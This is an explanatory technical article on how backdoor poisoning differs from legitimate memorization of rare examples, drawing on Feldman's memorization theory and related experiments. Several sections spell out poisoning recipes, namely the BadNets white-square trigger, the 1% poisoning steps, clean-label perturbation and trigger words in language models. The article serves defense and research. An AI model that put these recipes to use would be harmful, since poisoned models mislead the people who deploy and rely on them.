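# Telling backdoors apart from legitimate memorization of rare training examples

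## Backdoors, rare examples and the problem of separating them

A backdoor is a behavior that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model by adding or altering a small number of its training examples. The behavior appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a street-sign classifier with a backdoor might recognize ordinary stop signs but mistake a stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed-limit sign. The attacker's examples, called poison examples, can make up one percent of the training data or less.

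Training data can also contain small sets of unusual examples for legitimate reasons. A collection of wildlife photographs may include a dozen correctly labeled pictures of an uncommon beetle, and a model has little else from which to learn to recognize it. In both this case and a backdoor attack, the model learns a specific behavior from a small fraction of its data. How models learn determines whether the two cases are really the same, and whether a defense against backdoors must also prevent the model from learning to recognize the beetle.

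### How a model learns from examples

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each possible class, say 0.9 for "dog" and 0.06 for "cat", and the class with the highest probability is its prediction. A training example is an image together with a label, the class that someone has assigned to it. Training adjusts the weights to bring the predictions close to the labels across the whole training set, and the loss measures how far apart they are. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's label. This loss is about 0.1 when *p* = 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01.

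Nobody can solve this minimization exactly for a large network, so training takes many thousands of small steps. Each step uses a random handful of examples to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. The step then moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction (*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*, where *η* sets the size of the step). With cross-entropy, an example pushes the raw score of its own class in proportion to 1 − *p*, so an example at *p* = 0.01 pushes about a hundred times as hard as one at *p* = 0.99. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) builds an attack on the outsized effect that examples the model gets wrong have on its training.

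Modern networks are also overparameterized, meaning they have far more weights than they need to fit their training data. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million weights, while CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. A network of that size can bring the loss close to zero on the whole training set, including a few mislabeled images, and still do well on new images. Turner and colleagues point out that this made an older kind of poisoning attack less effective, in which the attacker added outliers to the training data to reduce a model's general accuracy. Such attacks worked mainly on simple models like linear classifiers. A more expressive network can memorize the outliers and perform as before on everything else, but the same spare capacity also allows it to learn a backdoor.

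Pretraining fits a language model to a huge body of text by the same method, except that the label is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. An attacker can target pretraining with doctored web pages or fine-tuning with doctored question-and-answer pairs. In both cases, the trigger is usually a word or phrase.

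### The standard patch attack

Most later work copies the attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and checks the result only on held-out ordinary images. They first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where the digit images are always dark. They added the trigger to copies of random training images, gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted, and put them in the training set. When the aim was to make the network read one chosen digit as another, its error on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network. It failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

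They then used American traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of the stop signs with triggers as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to meddle with the training procedure as well as the data, and they described the attack as working with poisons at "only 10%" of the training set. Later researchers gave the attacker less. The version now in common use needs access to the data alone, and on CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

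1. The attacker chooses a target class, say "airplane".
2. The attacker picks 500 of the 50,000 training images at random, which is 1%.
3. The attacker stamps a white square of 3 × 3 pixels into the lower right corner of each one and changes its label to "airplane".
4. The victim trains a model on the full set in the ordinary way.
5. From then on, anyone who stamps the same square onto a picture of a frog or a truck can expect the model to classify it as an airplane.

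The square covers less than 1% of each picture. But the 500 doctored images show frogs, trucks and everything else in the dataset, and the square is the only feature they share that is associated with the label "airplane", so linking the two is an efficient way to reduce the loss on all of them.

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images on which the model does what the attacker wants. Turner and colleagues write it as

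Pr[ *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y*<sub>target</sub> | *y* ≠ *y*<sub>target</sub> ],

where *f* is the trained model, *T* stamps the trigger onto the image *x*, and *y* is the image's true class. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. It matters more than it may seem: a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images really are airplanes, and a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10% on them. A recent survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, gives the formula without the condition, so a low success rate in one paper may not mean quite the same as in another.

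*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) gives figures for the white square trigger on CIFAR-10 at three levels of poisoning. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the clean accuracy of the same type of network trained without poisoned data.

| Share of training images with the trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
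| None | 93.65% | – |
| 1% | 93.12% | 74.20% |
| 5% | 92.35% | 89.52% |
| 10% | 91.82% | 93.79% |

At 1%, the attacker controls about three triggered images in four, and clean accuracy falls by half a point, which would hardly make a victim suspicious. Even fewer poison examples can work. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original attack on CIFAR-10 with a small black-and-white corner pattern, 75 were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses a similar method, with a white 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner and one fixed target class, but its poisoning rates are much higher, from 5% to 20%.

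Triggers can be patches, but Abbasi and colleagues also list faint patterns blended over the whole image, slight geometric warps, and natural objects such as a pair of glasses.

### Dirty-label and clean-label poisons

The 500 poison examples above are dirty-label poisons: the attacker has changed the label, and it is now wrong for the picture. Anyone who leafs through the training set and finds a frog under "airplane" may start asking questions. A clean-label poison avoids this because its label is true. The attacker stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. ("Clean" describes the label alone. A clean-label poison is still a poison.)

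Simply adding a trigger, such as a white square, to some images of the target class usually fails. A model can already recognize an airplane by its wings, so training does little to make it rely on the square. Turner and colleagues tried this on each of the ten classes. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. They then made the images harder to recognize before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly toward another class. The other, which worked better, altered the pixels within a fixed limit to raise the loss of a separately trained model as much as possible. The result still looks like an airplane to a person but is hard for a network to classify, so the trigger becomes the easiest cue to learn. With 75 such images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% on half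 of the classes.

Clean-label poisons still tend to be less effective per example. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured the model's accuracy on images with the trigger. That accuracy fell to about 20% under one dirty-label attack, but only to about 76% under a clean-label attack. With 5% of the data poisoned, it was 13% and 42%, respectively. Accuracy on clean images stayed near 87% throughout.

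### The long tail

CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images in each class, but data collected from the world is less even. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) presents 579,184 training images of 5,089 species, taken from a website where naturalists post and identify their sightings. The largest class has 435 times as many images as the smallest, while in ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of everyday objects, that ratio is below two. The iNaturalist ratio was measured after heavy filtering. The original archive had about 54,000 categories, of which more than 19,000 had a single observation, and the team kept only those with at least 20 observations from 20 different people.

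This is a long tail, meaning many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a large share of the data. Newer and larger collections also have long tails. *StreetTree* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 12 million street-view images of 8,363 tree species, most of which appear only rarely.

Examples can also be rare within a class. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) distinguishes atypical examples from small classes. In the iNaturalist data, for instance, some of the mammal photographs show only footprints or droppings. Van Horn and colleagues removed such pictures from the mammal test images but left them in the training set, which therefore contains paw prints that are correctly labeled but look quite unlike the other images of their species. A subpopulation is a group of similar inputs, such as the paw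 prints of one species or photographs of one dog breed from behind. Even a dataset with perfectly balanced classes, such as CIFAR-10, can have a long tail of subpopulations, so experiments on it can be relevant to rare examples.

### Four kinds of training example

Two ladybug species in the iNaturalist data can illustrate the kinds of example that matter here. They differ mainly in their number of spots, since one has two and the other has seven.

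| Kind | What it is | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A correctly labeled example with many others like it | A seven-spotted ladybug on a leaf, seen from above, under its right name |
| Rare valid | A correctly labeled example of a kind that appears only a few times in the data | A seven-spotted ladybug on its back, under its right name |
| Mislabeled by accident | An example with a wrong label that nobody intended | A two-spotted ladybug under the name of the seven-spotted |
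| Poison | An example that an attacker has inserted or altered to plant a backdoor | A ladybug with a white square in the corner, under the name of the attacker's target species |

Common examples cause no trouble, but rare valid examples, honest labeling mistakes and backdoor examples are easy to confuse because each may look like an exception to the patterns in the rest of the data. Van Horn and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 4% of labels are wrong in some of ImageNet's finer categories. *APEX* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish rare valid examples from mistakes in principle, since more data can reduce uncertainty about an atypical but valid example but not uncertainty from noise. More photographs of upturned ladybugs would help a model learn what an upturned ladybug looks like, whereas more random labeling errors would give it no pattern to learn.

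A dirty-label poison differs from a mistake in that it has a trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, an early work on detecting backdoors, defines a backdoor strictly, as a hidden pattern that produces an unexpected output "if and only if" the trigger is present. This excludes training a network to identify a photograph of Barack Obama as Bill Gates, a wrong and possibly malicious association that doesn't depend on a trigger.

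Clean-label poisons and rare valid examples are especially hard to tell apart. Both have correct labels, and both may contain something that few other images contain. By definition, they differ in that an attacker made the poison for a purpose, but a training set does not record why each example was made.

### The question in two parts

A model may fit poison examples and rare valid examples in the same way. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) summarizes the "long tail theory", which holds that atypical examples make up so much of real data that a model has to memorize them to do well on new inputs. Memorizing an example here means, roughly, depending on that particular example to get it right. A model that can memorize a dozen beetles might memorize a few dozen white squares by the same means. But "the same way" can refer to how hard the examples are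 to learn, how much the model depends on each one, or which parts of the network it uses to fit them, and the two kinds of example could be alike in one of these respects and differ in another.

A defense that stops a model from fitting poisons may also stop it from fitting rare valid examples. If a defender limits how far any single training example can move the weights, and both the backdoor and the rare valid examples depend on a few examples having a strong influence, the limit may remove both. Even if the model fits the two identically, a defender can still use evidence unrelated to fitting, such as a white square that appears in the same corner of 500 unrelated photographs. A crude defense can also remove both even if the network stores them separately.

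## Why accuracy on rare cases requires memorization

The most accurate image networks typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, including mislabeled ones, even on tasks where they get only 50% to 80% of new examples right. Machine-learning courses usually advise against this kind of fit. A model that only stores the answers to its training examples can't handle new ones, so the standard advice is to restrict the model until it can fit broad patterns but not individual oddities. Feldman (2019) offered an explanation in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* When the data has a long tail of rare cases, no learner can come close to the best possible accuracy without memorizing labels, and some of the labels it memorizes will be useless.

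### The memorization score

Feldman defined a memorization score for each training example. It is the difference between two probabilities, one for models trained with the example and one for models trained without it:

mem(*A*, *S*, *i*) = Pr[ *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = *y<sub>i</sub>* | *f* from *A*(*S*) ] − Pr[ *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = *y<sub>i</sub>* | *f* from *A*(*S*<sup>∖*i*</sup>) ]

Here *S* is the training set, a list of *n* examples, and example *i* is an input *x<sub>i</sub>* with its label *y<sub>i</sub>*. *S*<sup>∖*i*</sup> is the same list without example *i*. *A* is the training procedure, and *f* is the model it produces. Training is random because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Each probability is the share of such runs in which the model gives *x<sub>i</sub>* the label *y<sub>i</sub>*.

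Suppose 95 out of 100 models recognize a photograph of an upturned ladybug when it is in their training set, and only 10 out of 100 do when it is not. The photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. For an ordinary ladybug on a leaf, the two figures might be 99 and 98, which gives a score of 0.01, because models can learn to recognize it from the other ladybug photographs. Feldman suggests that a label counts as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed level, such as 0.5.

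The score is based on the label in the training set, whether or not that label is correct. A two-spotted ladybug mislabeled as a seven-spotted one can easily score 0.85 too, because hardly any model would give it that label without having trained on that example.

The average score over the training set equals the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. This holds on average over random training sets, up to a negligible difference. A network that gets all its training images right and 76% of new ones right therefore has an average score of about 0.24. A large gap is a sign that the network has memorized many labels, but it doesn't show whether memorizing them helped.

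### A model of the long tail

To answer that, Feldman set up a simplified setting in which almost nothing matters except frequency. Inputs are divided into *N* subpopulations, and all members of a subpopulation have the same label. A subpopulation's frequency is the share of all inputs that belong to it. A training set consists of *n* inputs drawn at random.

The learner may be given the general shape of the frequencies, for instance that a few subpopulations are common and thousands are rare, but not which subpopulation has which frequency. Formally, each subpopulation's frequency is drawn at random from a fixed list, and the frequencies are then rescaled to add up to 1. A separate random process chooses the labels, so a subpopulation's label carries no information about how common it is. The usual example of a long-tailed list is the Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item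 has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*.

In a training set drawn from a long-tailed distribution, many subpopulations are represented by a single example, which Feldman calls a singleton. If the learner cannot infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it can fit that label only by memorizing it. The assumption that these labels cannot be inferred will not hold for every task.

### What it costs not to fit a singleton

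Feldman's main theorem puts a price on each singleton that the learner gets wrong:

expected error of *A* ≥ lowest achievable error + *τ*<sub>1</sub> × expected number of singletons that *A* gets wrong

The price *τ*<sub>1</sub> depends only on the list of frequencies and the number of training examples:

*τ*<sub>1</sub> = E[ *α*²(1 − *α*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ] / E[ *α*(1 − *α*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ],

where *α* is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E means the average. The formula is easier to read than it looks. A subpopulation with frequency *α* has a chance of *nα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> of turning up exactly once in *n* draws. So *τ*<sub>1</sub> is an average of *α* that gives each frequency a weight in proportion to that chance. In other words, it is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that the training set contains it exactly once.

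The proof follows from this reading. A learner's error on new inputs is a sum over subpopulations, each contributing its frequency times the chance that the learner gets it wrong. The learner does not know the frequencies, but it can work out the expected frequency of each subpopulation from the number of times it has appeared. For every singleton, this is *τ*<sub>1</sub>. Labels and frequencies are independent, so the singletons a learner gets wrong are not expected to be rarer than the ones it gets right. Each mistake on a singleton therefore adds *τ*<sub>1</sub> to the expected error. Nothing offsets this loss, because when labels are correct the best learner repeats every label it has seen and makes its best guess about the subpopulations it hasn't. The same argument gives the expected error added by each mistake on a subpopulation seen twice, three times and so on.

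Take a training set of 50,000 examples and a cautious learner that fails to fit 5,000 of the singletons. Assume also that there are 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and that all labels are correct. For this case Feldman calculated a price of about 0.47/*n*, so a subpopulation seen once makes up, on average, one in about 106,000 future inputs. That sounds negligible, but there are 5,000 of them:

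5,000 × 0.47 / 50,000 = 0.047.

The learner's error is at least 4.7 percentage points above the lowest achievable, or 470 extra mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images. The added error for a subpopulation seen once in *n* draws is less than half the 1/*n* one might have guessed, because the list contains so many very rare subpopulations that some are bound to turn up by luck. The rarest has a frequency of only about 0.09/*n*.

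In this setting, about 17% of the training examples (8,500) are singletons. A learner that fits none of them and guesses among ten equally likely classes is still correct about 10% of the time. Feldman estimates that this learner loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy when the lowest achievable error is about 15%.

The error added by ignoring singletons depends heavily on how frequent the subpopulations are. It is large when subpopulations with frequencies around 1/*n* make up a substantial share of all inputs, because they are rare enough to appear only once in training but common enough to appear again in use. If every subpopulation is either far more common or far rarer than that, ignoring singletons adds almost no error, since the very rare cases a model could memorize are very unlikely to appear again.

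Limiting memorization also raises error more for some groups than for others. Feldman considered learners whose memorization score cannot exceed 0.5 on any example, in a setting with ten classes and 5,000 subpopulations. With 50,000 training examples, this cap adds about 1.5 percentage points to an unavoidable error of 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, it adds about 3.5 points to an unavoidable 11.3%. If the two cases are two groups of people in one dataset, the cap adds more than twice as much error for the smaller group.

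Wrong labels reduce the extra error caused by not memorizing singletons, but they do not eliminate it. Suppose a random label replaces the true one in a fifth of cases. A singleton's label is still far more likely to be right than any alternative, so the learner should still memorize it. Feldman's extension of the theorem multiplies the extra error by the margin between the probability that the given label is correct and the probability of the next best candidate. This margin is at least 0.8 in the example. The learner will memorize some wrong labels, but it will still be more accurate than if it refused to memorize singletons. In a crowded subpopulation, the other examples reveal the correct answer, so memorizing a wrong label can only reduce accuracy.

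The results above concern only labels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* summarizes a theorem by Brown and colleagues, who proved that for certain tasks a near-optimal model must retain almost all the information in its singleton training examples, including details irrelevant to the label. The survey adds that these tasks are extreme and it is unclear how the result carries over to data in which rare kinds appear more than once.

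### Useful and useless examples can look the same

In Feldman's model, a learner needs to memorize some useless examples because it can't distinguish them from useful ones during training. A singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation, looks the same whether or not similar examples will appear later.

The same paper gives an artificial example in which the training set again has 50,000 examples. Half of all inputs come from 25,000 moderately rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 2.5 billion. On average, the training set will contain about 9,200 singletons from the moderately rare subpopulations and nearly 25,000 from the outliers. Memorizing the 9,200 determines the learner's answer for 18% of future inputs, while memorizing the 25,000 determines it for only about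 0.001%. A learner that knew the frequencies could therefore ignore the outliers and lose almost no accuracy. But a learner with only the training set cannot tell which of the roughly 34,000 singletons are outliers, so it has to memorize them all or lose accuracy on a good part of the 18%.

Standard methods for choosing how flexible a model should be fail here for the same reason. Their error bounds must hold for any frequencies, so they have to allow for the possibility that every singleton is an outlier, in which case memorizing any of them would not help.

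*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes a training example by its memorization score, which is its effect on the model's prediction for that same example, and by the largest effect it has on any test input. Rare valid examples and mislabeled ones both have high memorization scores, but only the valid ones help the model get other inputs right. Detecting this difference requires a suitable test input, and there may be none available for a rare subpopulation.

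The theorem applies regardless of why an example is in the data. A lone, unusual-looking poison example is a singleton, so a learner that fits every singleton will fit it too.

In the basic version of the model, inputs are points without shape, color or resemblance to one another, so the only evidence about a singleton is its count and its label. A real photograph offers much more evidence, and a person can often use it to tell a useful example from a useless one. For instance, a person can see that a crab labeled "lobster" is a mistake, while a lobster half hidden by clutter is not. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* lists indistinguishability among the theory's assumptions, along with a low rate of wrong labels. It criticizes treating atypical examples and errors as one category, because researchers who do so may discard rare valid examples as outliers.

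### Tests on images

The true subpopulations and their frequencies are unknown in real data, so nobody can check the theorem directly. Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested two of its consequences in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. If the theory is right, models should be less accurate when trained without the examples they memorize, and many of those examples should each help the model classify a few similar test images.

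Feldman and Zhang first had to estimate the memorization scores. Computing them as defined requires retraining many times without each example, which means millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Instead, they trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so about 70% of the models had seen any given image and 30% had not. The image's score was the difference in how often the two groups labeled it correctly. Because every model contributed to the estimate for every image, they needed only 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The result is an average over smaller training sets, so it only approximates the defined score.

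About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. High scores were much less common on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. When Feldman and Zhang looked at the images, those with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those near 1 were a mix of atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images, as expected from the theory.

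Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with high memorization scores and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the same number of images were removed at random. So the memorized images helped accuracy more than average, even though some were mislabeled. But the difference is under one point, and the experiment does not show how the images helped. Hard examples might improve a model's accuracy on a class in general rather than on a few rare cases.

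Feldman and Zhang's search for pairs of training and test images is better evidence. They looked for training images with a memorization score of at least 0.25 whose inclusion in the training set raised the chance of correctly classifying some test image of the same class by at least 0.15.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images in the pairs | Share of the test set | Test images that depend on a single training image |
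|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in these pairs depended on only one training image, as Feldman's account of singletons requires. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images that appeared in pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Accuracy hardly changed on the other test images, so the memorized images had helped almost exclusively with a few test images similar to them.

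Some of that contribution is an artifact of how people collected the data. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. Memorizing a picture helps if the test set contains nearly the same picture, but it doesn't help a model recognize new lobsters. However, more than 80% of the pairs were below 0.4, and most of those did not come from the same series. The effect is therefore real, but the 2.54 points probably overstate how much memorization improves accuracy on fresh data.

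### Tests on text

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal experiment on three language tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model. On all three tasks, removing the most memorized training examples lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. For the film reviews, removing the most memorized 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

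They also measured how atypical the memorized reviews were, which Feldman and Zhang had judged by inspection. The film dataset labels individual phrases and whole sentences, and a typical negative sentence contains few positive phrases. The average share of positive phrases was 23% among all negative sentences, 36% among the most memorized tenth, and 15% among the least memorized tenth. One of the top examples praises a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it for its clichés. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, a highly memorized example required the model to know that someone playing a keyboard is playing the piano, and the words "keyboard" and "piano" occurred together only twice in the training data.

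The evidence from text is weaker in one respect, because Zheng and Jiang computed their scores with influence functions instead of retraining models. Influence functions estimate from a single trained model what would happen if an example counted for slightly less, and Usynin and colleagues report that such estimates often agree poorly with actual retraining. But Zheng and Jiang did retrain models for the removal experiment, and when they ran it on CIFAR-10 images with the same kind of score, they saw the pattern that Feldman and Zhang had found.

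### How well the assumptions hold

The theorem applies to real networks only if fitting one example helps with others of its kind, a link Feldman calls coupling. Without it, a model could store the training labels in a lookup table and be no more accurate on new examples. When coupling is weaker, each unfitted singleton adds proportionally less error. Feldman showed that coupling holds for nearest-neighbor methods, which copy the label of the most similar training example, if the subpopulations form tight clusters. It also holds for certain linear classifiers when the data has very many dimensions. For deep networks, he argued only that they resemble both kinds of method, so the main evidence there is the pairs of similar images.

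Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, found that memorization can help even with inputs that do not closely resemble any training example. They proved that a linear model that fits its training data can learn many features that each appear only once in that data, and then handle new combinations of them. They also trained small networks to add the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from another alphabet, each of which appeared once in the training set. The test inputs paired two of these ten characters in combinations absent from the training set.

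A network that read each image separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18 when it memorized its training data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, strong enough to prevent memorization, the test loss rose to 2.87, while the training loss rose only from 0.0004 to 0.02. A network that processed the three images as a single picture had a test loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. It had also memorized the rare characters but could not use them in new combinations. The test used the same images of the ten characters as the training set, so the experiment tests recombination of memorized items and does not show that the network would recognize a new drawing of the same character.

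Another assumption is that the correct label cannot be inferred from the rest of the data. This often fails for mislabeled examples. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple networks were trained on data with 20% of the labels deliberately corrupted. Early in training, they gave the true label for 96% of the corrupted examples. With 80% corrupted, the figure was still 83%. Accuracy on new data peaked between the third and sixth pass through the training set. The networks began memorizing the wrong labels around the tenth to twelfth pass, and accuracy on new data declined as memorization progressed. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes the same order of events in language models that learned addition from data containing some wrong sums. By step 4,000, the models correctly answered nearly all the problems with wrong sums, though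 they had never seen the correct answers to those problems. Only later did they memorize the wrong ones.

These wrong labels occur among many similar examples, where a pattern or rule gives the right answer and, according to Feldman, memorizing is unnecessary. The results narrow the range of cases in which useful and useless examples look the same, but that range still includes true singletons. The order of learning also varies. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), the models fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, and the difference was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. Those models reached full accuracy on their training data long before they did well on new problems, so when they memorized the wrong answers, they had probably not yet learned a rule that contradicted those answers.

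A more direct challenge comes from experiments that try to suppress memorization. Arpit and colleagues reported in 2017 that restricting a network in certain ways reduces its ability to fit random labels while hardly affecting its accuracy on real ones, and concluded that learning does not require memorization. Feldman replied that nearly all of their restricted networks still fitted the real training data almost perfectly while classifying at most 78% of new images correctly, which by his definition means they were still memorizing a great deal.

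Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) suppressed memorization much more strongly in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer trained to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. Since the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the extra layer can succeed only if the representation identifies the individual image. In an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for making the random labels predictable, until the extra layer did no better than chance.

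On the full ImageNet, with about 1,280 images per class, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, with 500 images per class, it lowered test accuracy, and on small subsets of ImageNet it did not help. When Becker and colleagues added wrong labels to ImageNet, the penalty brought substantial gains. On ImageNet-LT, a version of the dataset with a deliberately long tail, the network trained with the penalty could no longer recognize the classes with few training images. Becker and colleagues attribute these results to how densely the data covers each class. If a network cannot rely on individual images but has many examples of a class, it uses features that the class shares. With only a handful of examples, the features they have in common may be accidental.

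The gain on the full ImageNet may not contradict the theory, for two reasons. First, the penalty acted on the last layer of the network, and memorization increased in some of the earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers at once, memorization fell throughout and the gain in accuracy disappeared. Second, Feldman's theorem compares a learner with the best one possible. It does not imply that any given network will improve with more memorization, since a real network, unlike the ideal learner, may distort its predictions elsewhere to fit one odd example. A restriction can therefore raise average accuracy on well-covered data and still lower accuracy on the rarest classes, as it did on ImageNet-LT.

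## One memorized example and a pattern shared by many

Feldman's memorization score measures the effect of one training example at a time, but a backdoor usually comes from many examples. If one poisoned example is removed, the model still learns the same association from the others. Whether a backdoor counts as memorization therefore depends on how much of the training set is left out.

### Leaving out one example or all of them

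Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of dogs by breed. An attacker adds 100 poisoned photographs to its training set. They show dogs of many breeds, and each has a white square in the corner and the label "poodle". The training set also contains 100 correctly labeled photographs of otterhounds, a rare breed. Two other photographs are one of a beagle labeled "poodle" by mistake and one of a shaved poodle that looks like no other poodle in the data.

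The group effect extends the memorization score to a set of examples *G*. For an input *x* and a label *y*, it is

Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* | *f* from *A*(*S*) ] − Pr[ *f*(*x*) = *y* | *f* from *A*(*S*∖*G*) ],

where *S*∖*G* is the training set without any of the examples in *G*. When *G* contains a single example and *x* is that example, the group effect is the same as the memorization score. The figures below are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a model gives one of the examples its training label.

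| Examples | Full training set | Without that one example | Without the whole group | Memorization score | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 poisons with a white square | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 100 otterhounds | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| One mislabeled beagle | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One shaved poodle | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A model trained without one of the poisons still learns from the other 99 to link the square to "poodle", so it gives the missing picture that label anyway. By Feldman's suggested cutoff of 0.5, the model has not memorized any of the 100 poisons, but removing all 100 would remove the backdoor. The mislabeled beagle is different because nothing else in the data supports its label.

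The otterhounds have the same profile as the poisons, and the shaved poodle has the same profile as the mislabeled beagle. The group effect therefore separates shared patterns from lone examples, but not bad examples from good ones.

The choice of *x* matters for clean-label poisons. If the attacker had stamped the square only on real poodles, models would recognize most of those poodles with or without the poisons, so the group effect on them would be small. The backdoor would show up only on a dog of another breed with the square added. A defender also has to know which examples form the group, and a large training set has too many possible groups to test all of them.

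Experiments confirm that a model can learn an example strongly even when the example's memorization score is low. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1,000 unique question-and-answer pairs and another 100 pairs that each had four near-duplicates, copies with one token of the answer replaced. They trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 times, each time on a random half of the data. Their version of the memorization score, called self-influence, is how much a pair's loss falls when the training set includes it. Self-influence averaged 1.41 for the unique pairs and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates.

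Yet the models had learned the near-duplicates better. Meeus and colleagues gave the models only the questions and measured how much the generated answers overlapped with the true ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.36 for question-answer pairs with near-duplicates and 0.07 for unique pairs. The experiment supports the illustration only by analogy, because these near-duplicates share almost all of their text, while poisons may share only a trigger.

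### Memorizing an element

In *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that a backdoor in a language model is memorization of an element of the text instead of a whole example. An element can be a word, a phrase, a clause, a sentence structure or a writing style. They say that a model *M* has β-memorization of a trigger element *e* with target label *y<sub>t</sub>* if

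Pr[ *M*(*x* ⊕ *e*) = *y<sub>t</sub>* ] ≥ β

for every input *x* that lacks the element and that the model does not already label *y<sub>t</sub>*. Here *x* ⊕ *e* is the input with the element added. If the trigger is the meaningless word "tq" and β is 0.95, adding "tq" to any negative film review makes the model call it positive at least 95% of the time.

Feldman's score compares models trained on two sets of data, while β-memorization describes the behavior of one trained model, whatever caused that behavior. A model that had learned a rule from a million clean examples could also satisfy the definition. β-memorization is therefore a very strong association between an element and a label, which the word "memorization" describes only loosely.

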